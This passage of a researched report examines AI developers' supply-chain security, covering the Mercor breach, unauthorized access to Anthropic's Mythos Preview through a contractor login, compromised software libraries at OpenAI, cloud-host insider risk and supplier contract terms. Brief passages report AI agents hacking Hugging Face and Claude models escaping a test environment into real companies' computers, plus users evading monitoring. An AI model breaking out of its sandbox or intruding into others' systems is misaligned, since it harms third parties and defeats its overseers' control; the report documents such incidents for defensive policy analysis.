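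The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the secrets at risk are the criteria for choosing data, the rules for labeling it and the strategies for training on it. It argues that a rival can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. The method is probably worth more over time, because a company that understands it can order similar data in any field, but finished data saves money immediately. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* notes that the thieves allegedly offered nonexclusive use of the stolen data for $1 million, less than the more than $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors each day.

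That price would be a bargain only if the files contained a lot of finished expert work, and Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much they contained. The low price may suggest that they didn't contain much, since a gang that was sure it had several developers' training secrets could presumably have asked for more. But criminals may not recognize the value of what they steal.

Such secrets are spread across several systems rather than kept in one well-guarded database. TechInformed found in Mercor's help pages that the company's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, which are ordinary office tools for messages, tables and notes. People suing Mercor also allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organization that tracks complaints against companies. Such a screenshot could show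 a customer's task, its instructions and the model's answer. Mercor has said it strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits over its hiring practices and data handling.

Several factors limit the value of these secrets. Many contractors have to read a project's instructions to do the work, so a rival could learn some of those instructions by having someone apply for a job. Engineers also take knowledge with them when they move between developers. Training data loses value as models improve, because a model that already reviews contracts well learns little from another thousand easy ones. Still, a thief inside the vendor's systems might see the projects of several competing developers at once, whereas a contractor sees only one project at a time.

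### What the theft cost Mercor

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and set no date for resuming it. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) and The Next Web both attribute this to Wired, and Meta had made no public statement by April 4. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its current projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure.

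The breach seems to have done little damage to Mercor's business. On June 25 the company announced that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in talks to raise money at twice its October valuation. The article's headline says the breach "cost it Meta", which seems to conflict with Mercor's announcement unless Meta had returned or Mercor did not count it as a frontier lab. Neither company appears to have explained the discrepancy.

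If a vendor can lose data and then sell more, customers are not putting much pressure on other vendors to spend on security. However, after the breach Mercor checked the outside software it depends on, began replacing its passwords and keys regularly, tightened its network controls, and hired independent researchers to test its defenses. It also added round-the-clock monitoring for intruders, which suggests that it had no such monitoring before, or a weaker version.

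Kannegieter worries that companies will stop paying for expensive datasets if competitors can use stolen copies for free. Mercor's growth is early evidence against this, though one theft with an unknown buyer is a weak test. He also argues that the US government should help protect such vendors with threat information, security testing and help after an attack, much as the NSA does for defense contractors. Mercor can afford its own testing and monitoring, so his argument is strongest for threat information, since no company can buy what an intelligence agency knows about foreign hackers.

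### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on some of them. Anthropic therefore limited access to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

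A small group gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good reason to believe that it used the model.

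SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays an account from Bloomberg's source of how the group gained access. One member had a login through their job at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined it with details from the Mercor breach to work out where the new model was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, likewise reports that the group made an educated guess based on leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the same guess but does not mention Mercor, so the link between the two cases depends largely on Bloomberg's source.

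If the source is right, the information spread quickly, since Lapsus$ announced the Mercor theft only eight days before the hobbyists reached Mythos Preview. The reports do not explain how the hobbyists got the details, but Lapsus$ had put samples online, so they may not have had to buy them. The link is also compatible with Mercor's finding that the impact on customers was very limited, because information about how a company names and arranges its systems would account for few of the stolen files but can save an intruder a lot of guessing.

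A well-designed system checks whether each person has permission to use a specific restricted model, so knowing where the model is should not be enough to use it. Either the contractor's login had more access than the job required, or a system failed to check its permissions. Public accounts do not establish which happened, or whether the mistake was Anthropic's or the vendor's.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed that claim, or to have published the results of its investigation by early December 2026.

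The group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report, and reportedly still had access. Anthropic said only that it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists, much as the Adelaide firm learned of its intruder from outsiders. The hobbyists reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice them. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would have missed them, but checking who was using the contractor's login, and for what, might have caught them.

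David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His point about numbers is sound, but the person in this case worked for a contractor that tested models. Anthropic would have had to watch its evaluators as closely as its announced partners, since both could reach the model.

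### Using a model and copying its weights

There is no public evidence that the group obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Its members used Mythos Preview the way ordinary customers use a chatbot, by sending requests to servers that ran the model and getting answers back. The weights stayed on those servers. Whoever runs the servers can record requests, refuse some, and close the account.

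Someone who copied the weights could run the model on other computers without any of these controls. They could also train it further to remove its safeguards and give copies to anyone. Closing the contractor's account would not stop this, and Anthropic would have no way to recover the copies.

Temporary use can still do lasting harm. If the group had asked the model to find flaws in a web browser, its members could have kept the answers after losing access. An outsider can also collect many of a model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, known as distillation, copies some of the original model's abilities without requiring its weights. Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek, of distilling Claude models on a large scale. A small group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks out of curiosity probably did neither, but an attacker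 with the same access could have done either.

The Mythos case is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. Evaluators have to query a model but usually do not need a copy of it, so a developer can give contractors access without giving them the weights. This approach does not work for the data vendor, which has to know what training examples are for in order to write them.

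### Later attacks through shared software and a hosting company

Even OpenAI, which has far more money than most vendors, twice ran malicious code from software libraries in 2026. On March 31, a week after the LiteLLM attack, hackers altered Axios, a popular library that programs use to send requests over the internet. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), one of the company's automated processes downloaded and ran the altered version. That process had access to the certificate that identifies a Mac application as OpenAI's, which a thief could use to make a fake version of ChatGPT look genuine. OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or intellectual property.

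OpenAI traced the problem to a process that did not require an exact version of one component or a waiting period for newly published packages. It began adding such protections but had not finished by May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malicious code in another library reached two employees' computers that did not yet have the new settings. The hackers stole a limited number of passwords or keys from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained certificates for OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace certificates a second time. It again found no evidence of stolen customer data or intellectual property.

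Waiting before installing new software releases is a simple defense against this kind of attack. PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM in 40 minutes, so a company that waited even one day would have avoided them. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless someone has the authority and time to make exceptions. It works only if someone else finds the malicious code before the wait ends.

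Another incident involved Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) summarizes a complaint that Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver, filed on November 17. According to the complaint, Fireworks AI reported on October 6 that it had found unauthorized use of its internal passwords. Komorski alleges that an intruder reached images of drivers' licenses and keys and other secrets tied to some customers' accounts. This account gives only Komorski's side, since Bot Mutiny did not review any response from Fireworks.

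Mercor knew about its customers' plans. Fireworks, if the account is accurate, created a different kind of exposure because it held keys that could let an intruder act as its customers elsewhere. North Korean hackers gained a similar advantage through the South Korean maintenance company. There appears to be no public evidence that the intruder at Fireworks copied anyone's model.

In July 2026, some of the intruders were AI models. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) covers the resulting lawsuit. Preventing such intrusions depends on controlling the models as well as securing vendors.

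### Criminals, hobbyists and state attackers

The known actors in the Mercor and Mythos cases were criminals and hobbyists, not states. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ wanted money, and the Discord group reportedly wanted to try a new model. Neither case is evidence that a government has stolen an AI developer's secrets through a vendor.

These cases also do not show that governments have left such vendors alone. Lapsus$ announced its theft because it wanted someone to pay, and somebody with knowledge of the Discord group talked to a reporter. Spies usually have no reason to do either. If criminals and governments had stolen from equal numbers of data vendors, the public would probably still have heard mostly about the criminals. Kannegieter raises the possibility that more sophisticated hackers were also trying to get Mercor's data, but says that this is speculation.

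Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could reach Mythos, "it's already been breached by China", but offered no evidence of such a breach. A major intelligence service could probably do what a few hobbyists did, but the hobbyists had the unusual advantage that one of them already worked for the right contractor. A foreign service would have had to recruit such a person, place one there or steal a login, though it may well be able to do all three.

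A government or a company it supports could also benefit from a criminal theft by buying the stolen data. Any large AI developer could have afforded Mercor's data at the alleged price of $1 million, though no buyer is publicly known. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the data, given the accusations that they have already copied American models through distillation.

The closest thing to a report of state access came in June 2026 and concerned Mythos 5, a later model. The US government imposed export restrictions on it and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and Anthropic blocked public access to both. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Officials also reportedly worried about a way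 around the models' safeguards. Representative Liccardo's office describes a separate concern about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos.

The restrictions ended on June 30, after negotiations that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) describes as held out of public view, so their end is little evidence about whether the suspicion was correct. Even if the suspicion was correct, the report was about access to the model and contained no claim that anyone had copied its weights.

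A state-linked group seems to have made the altered version of the Axios library that ran inside OpenAI. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a suspected North Korean group that steals for money. Because a huge number of companies use Axios, OpenAI may not have been the target, and nothing public suggests that the group wanted AI secrets.

The North Korean hackers who reached OpenAI by altering Axios may have used a login that criminals had stolen for their own reasons. To alter the library, the hackers needed its maintainer's login, and Hartman could not determine where they got it. TeamPCP's software collected logins of that type, and passwords stolen in TeamPCP's campaign had circulated on a criminal forum shortly before the attack.

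## How far the defense comparison fits AI developers' suppliers and cloud partners

AI developers' suppliers are more varied than the parts makers in a weapons program. A data vendor may know what a developer wants its next model to learn, while a cloud company runs the computers that hold the model. This table lists six kinds of supplier. The sizes are rough because nobody appears to publish a census of these suppliers.

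| Supplier | What it may hold | Typical size | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendors | Training methods: instructions, scoring guides, examples of a model's mistakes | From small specialists to Mercor, with a $10 billion valuation | The developer, and auditors the vendor hires |
| Outside evaluators | Access to unreleased models, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Mostly startups and research groups | The developer, under contract |
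| Cloud hosts | Weights, source code, customer data and physical access to the machines | Often among the world's largest companies | The developer, and auditors the host hires |
| Software libraries | Usually no secrets, but the code may run where it can read passwords and source code | From one volunteer to a funded startup | Often nobody in particular |
| Data-center builders | Building plans, and physical access during construction | Large contractors with many small subcontractors | The company that orders the building |
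| Hardware makers | Chip designs, and control of the built-in software on each machine | Global companies with long supply chains | The cloud host or developer that buys the machines |

One developer can have several suppliers of each kind. Anthropic trains its models partly on data from labeling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It has also divided its computing among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, an analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

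### What carries over from defense

The scoring guide for a training project, like the bracket drawing, has to go to a smaller firm that needs it to do the job. RAND researchers describe such know-how as spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, which makes it much harder to contain than a model's weights.

Developers also have trouble seeing past their direct suppliers. A developer that asked Mercor about its software might have learned of LiteLLM, but probably not of Trivy, the scanner where that attack began. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, published in June 2025, require suppliers to name every critical sub-supplier on request. The Pentagon had no such requirement when the Defense Logistics Agency asked suppliers about their sources and many refused to answer. Even with that requirement, probably no one would list a free scanner two steps below the vendor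 as a critical supplier.

The Adelaide firm held files from several weapons programs, and some AI vendors work for several competing developers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies Irregular, an Israeli startup, as the outside tester involved in separate incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2026, and Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) also reports the connection. In Anthropic's case, a test environment had internet access by mistake, and Claude models got into real companies' computers. The incidents are evidence that several developers can depend on the same small company, but there is no public sign that anyone stole secrets from Irregular.

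OpenAI has begun to restrict such overlap. Its *Professional services security measures*, published in June 2026, bar a consultant on an OpenAI project from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval. The rule applies to individual staff, so the consultant's employer can still serve both labs and hold both sets of files if it keeps them separate. The terms cover professional-services firms, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent rule for data vendors.

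The largest AI companies have been the first to defend themselves against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation of these defenses. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees, and Meta keeps most of its staff out of the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects could instead apply to a data vendor, whose much larger and faster-changing workforce is harder to vet.

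Anthropic has acknowledged a gap of this kind. From April 2026, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published after the testing incidents, says this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

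### Weights can stay in fewer places than training methods

Defense contractors have to share a fighter jet's drawings with suppliers, who make the parts in their own workshops. AI developers need to share a model's weights much less, because customers and most evaluators can use the model without a copy and data vendors rarely need the model.

The size of the weights also makes them easier to protect. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second (both figures are invented). A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the company time to notice. At the same speed, the 8 gigabytes of encrypted data that left the Adelaide firm would take a little over two hours. A 200-kilobyte scoring guide would take a fifth of a second,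 so a speed limit does almost nothing to protect training methods.

Much of the public work on this problem builds on a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels range from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments even when the developer is their top priority. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later listed supply-chain attacks from the report, including attacks through "vendors with access to information". Nevo also argued that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

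Two later publications extend this work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a paper from May 2026, sets out a first version of requirements for AI data centers at the highest security level. RAND's follow-up report defines five levels of protection for the know-how behind the models. That report is more relevant to data vendors, but it describes what each level would involve without recommending one.

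Model weights kept in "a few places" may still be in many buildings. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that customers can use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, and infers that copies of the weights are in many ordinary data centers. The inference is reasonable, although a region can offer a model even if some of its data centers don't have a copy. Weights may also be on researchers' laptops. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept them there but would probably confine them to data centers in the future.

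### Cloud hosts and the attackers that developers exclude

A defense subcontractor such as the bracket shop is much smaller than the prime contractor, but a cloud host is often much bigger than the AI developer it serves. Amazon, which is first on the Fortune 500, has defended other companies' data for years, and its security staff is probably larger than any AI developer's. For ordinary hackers, the weights may therefore be easiest to steal from the developer's own network, not from outside it as the defense comparison would suggest.

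A cloud host's interests can also conflict with those of the AI developer it serves. Fortune (2026) notes that Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's and develops its own, and quotes an analyst's view that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Google and Microsoft also develop competing models. In defense, a machine shop rarely competes with the prime contractor for a fighter contract. However, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and a host that stole from one customer could lose many others.

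According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, partners that run its models must have security equivalent to its own, including a second login step, approval for access, separation from other customers' systems, protection against insiders, activity logs, and tests by friendly hackers. These measures are part of ASL-3, a package Anthropic adopted for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

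Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover government programs that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with similar resources. According to Anthropic's policy history, in May 2025 the company also excluded all insiders working for a government and all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the model weights.

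Anthropic employees and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wrote the post about cloud regions, disagreed about whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders. Habryka argued that most readers would take "insiders" to mean only people who work at Anthropic. On that narrow reading, Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives could send people into the data centers. Habryka estimated that the narrow reading would exclude 50 to 100 people from the promise, while the broader one would exclude 2,000 to 3,000.

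Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments without exceptions. A colleague wrote that theft by a partner's executives was unlikely and outside the policy's scope. The colleague also doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka also thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

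Data-center technicians are probably a more important case than executives, because a foreign government could recruit or threaten a single technician without any executive knowing. The policy excluded government programs that specifically target Anthropic, whether or not the technician counts as an insider. It therefore gave no assurance against the main kind of attacker in this comparison with defense.

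The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's Level 4, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone. The policy also suggests that developers under credible industry-wide safety rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. That would solve the problem of rival hosts only if such rules existed and the hosts followed them.

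Other developers have promised less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some have committed to protect weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

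Special hardware may eventually reduce the need to trust a host. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes devices that would physically enforce limits on access to the model weights, so that a technician with possession of the machine could not extract them. The developer would instead have to trust whoever designed and built the device, and its maker would become a much more attractive target.

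### Each developer writes its own terms

The Pentagon buys the finished weapon and can require a security clause throughout the chain of contracts below it. An AI developer sells to many customers, none of which has that power over the developer's supply chain. A developer that works for the Pentagon may have to accept the Pentagon's clause, but that clause protects Pentagon information and would not normally cover a scoring guide for a commercial model.

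A California law on advanced AI works differently. It requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's description of the framework it wrote to comply. That framework covers the protection of model weights. Publication lets outsiders criticize a developer's plans, but it does not give a data vendor a list of required measures.

Developers therefore write their own terms for suppliers. On paper, OpenAI's are stricter than the Pentagon's in several ways.

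| Subject | Pentagon | OpenAI's general supplier terms, June 2025 | OpenAI's professional-services terms, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours, to the Pentagon | 48 hours, to OpenAI | 24 hours, to OpenAI |
| Subcontractors | Same clause | Terms at least as strict | Terms at least as strict, and OpenAI's prior approval |
| Outside audit | Suspended in July 2026 | Every year | Periodic |
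| Customer's right to inspect | The Pentagon can demand access to equipment after an incident | OpenAI can review records and facilities with reasonable notice | Same as the general terms |

Unlike a prime contractor under the Pentagon's clause, OpenAI hears about an incident directly from the supplier and can inspect the supplier without waiting for an incident. But a published term is weak evidence of what suppliers do. Auditors found that many contractors did not follow the Pentagon's clause, which also looked demanding. A job advertisement from OpenAI describes security reviews of vendors, cloud partners and chip suppliers that would go "beyond questionnaires" and examine systems and records. It shows that OpenAI wants to make such checks, but not how many it has made.

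OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, also applies to subcontractors and lower-tier suppliers. Its section on companies that provide human-made data is mostly about the workers' psychological health, pay and privacy. Another section requires suppliers to get approval for any AI tool or outside data processor that handles OpenAI's data. It is unclear whether a free library like LiteLLM, running on a vendor's own servers, would need this approval.

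Anthropic's newest published requirements, from August 2026, are for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks these evaluators to run the tests without internet access by default, check the setup before each evaluation, and monitor the model continuously. These measures are mainly meant to stop a model from escaping the test environment, and would do less to stop a spy from stealing an evaluator's login. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* adds that evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, and that no independent regulator checks whether the test environments are safe.

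An AI developer's contract terms can't easily cover free software, because a company that installs a library usually doesn't negotiate with the people who wrote it. One altered library can also reach thousands of companies in an hour, whereas a thief has to break into machine shops one at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, calls this common-mode exposure, meaning that many systems can fail together because they share a model, service or library. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) adds that much of the software around AI models is young, changes quickly and runs on poorly protected systems. Better security at each vendor helps less against an altered library than against a break-in, because careful and careless vendors may install the same update.

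### Government plans to share warnings

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It also called on agencies to help leading American AI developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. A small data vendor probably counts as neither critical infrastructure nor a leading AI developer.

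Later proposals have mostly focused on developers too. Hersman reviews several from think tanks in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). One would create a single federal office to collect and share information on AI risks, another would give developers national-security intelligence, and a third would expand information sharing with the AI industry. Hersman's main concern is the misuse of powerful models, and as Hersman describes them, none of the proposals singles out data vendors or evaluators.

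A program limited to developers would resemble the Pentagon's early threat-sharing program, which left out most of the companies that held the data. There are far fewer AI developers than prime contractors and their major suppliers, so each developer could in principle warn its own vendors, but only if the government let it pass the warnings on. Hersman describes trust between the government and AI companies as low after the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, and this low trust may make companies reluctant to report their own break-ins.

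### The defense remedies at one data vendor

An imaginary vendor has 40 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and it pays 600 lawyers to write training examples for two competing developers. Under RAND's 2020 model of defense firms, it would spend about $28,000 a year on security. The other costs below are also illustrative, because developers and vendors generally do not publish theirs.

The first remedy is to pass security duties down through contracts. If the vendor uses 15 outside services and spends 20 hours reviewing and negotiating terms with each, at $150 an hour, the work would cost $45,000, more than its whole security budget. The negotiations would probably fail because many of these services are much larger than the vendor. A company that provides office chat to thousands of businesses is unlikely to change its contract for a 40-person customer. In defense, large companies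 usually pass duties down to small ones, but here a small company would often have to impose them on a larger one.

The vendor may also sign terms it cannot meet. OpenAI's general terms call for round-the-clock video surveillance wherever a supplier stores or accesses OpenAI's data. Read literally, that includes the home of any lawyer who opens a project on a laptop there. The 2026 terms for professional services more realistically call for such surveillance only where it suits the building and the risk. If a customer does not enforce an impossible term, the vendor may reasonably wonder which other terms matter.

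Yearly audits would cost more. The Pentagon estimates that a small supplier's first audit costs about $102,000, which would be about a tenth of the vendor's annual profit at a 10 percent profit margin. Both developers could accept the same audit report, so a second customer wouldn't have to double the cost. As in defense, an audit would probably catch basic lapses but miss problems that arose later. The vendor would also choose and pay the auditor.

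A developer could also inspect its own vendors. If it had 200, inspecting each once a year for two person-weeks would take about eight full-time inspectors. A large developer could hire them far more easily than the Pentagon can arrange tens of thousands of audits. The inspectors would still see only direct suppliers, and they would have to avoid looking at work those suppliers do for rivals.

That conflict also limits the third remedy, having someone else protect the supplier. The Pentagon does not compete with its contractors, so in principle it can monitor a shop that works for both Boeing and Lockheed. If an AI developer monitored the whole network of a vendor it shared with a competitor, it could learn what the competitor was training its model to do. The vendor would need a neutral security company, or each developer would have to protect only its own work.

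The easiest way to do this is for each developer to provide a protected online workspace. At $50 per lawyer per month, the 600 accounts would cost $360,000 a year. The vendor could not afford that, but two large AI developers could easily share it. The instructions and finished examples would stay on the developers' systems, as Mercor says they do for many of its customers. This would most likely fail if employees discussed difficult examples in the vendor's own chat channels, or if someone stole a lawyer's login. Each workspace also has to be separate from the developer's other systems. Otherwise, a stolen login could give access to an unreleased model, as a contractor's login reportedly did in the Mythos case.

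The last remedy is to share less information with the vendor and require it to delete more of what it holds. A lawyer has to know what makes a contract risky, but may not need to know which developer ordered the work or how many points each answer earns. The developer could add the points later. This takes staff time and may lower the quality of the data, because lawyers who cannot see the scoring are more likely to emphasize the wrong things. A thief could also work out much of the scoring from a few hundred finished examples.

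Deleting old files has fewer drawbacks. If the vendor finishes one project a month and keeps the files for two years, a thief will find about 24 finished projects. Deleting them after two months reduces that to two. The developer keeps its own copy, so the main drawback is the work of finding every file in the vendor's email, chat and backups.

OpenAI's general terms require suppliers to return or delete its data when an agreement ends, with exceptions for backups and legal duties. Its data-processing terms add that deleted OpenAI data must be unrecoverable on the systems of suppliers and their subprocessors. But an agreement may last for years, and files from finished projects can pile up before it ends. The professional-services terms make this worse by setting a seven-year retention period for confidential data unless the contract or a data-handling plan sets a different one. A deletion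 deadline for each project would protect more data than one for the whole agreement, but it would not protect data from projects still in progress when a theft occurs.
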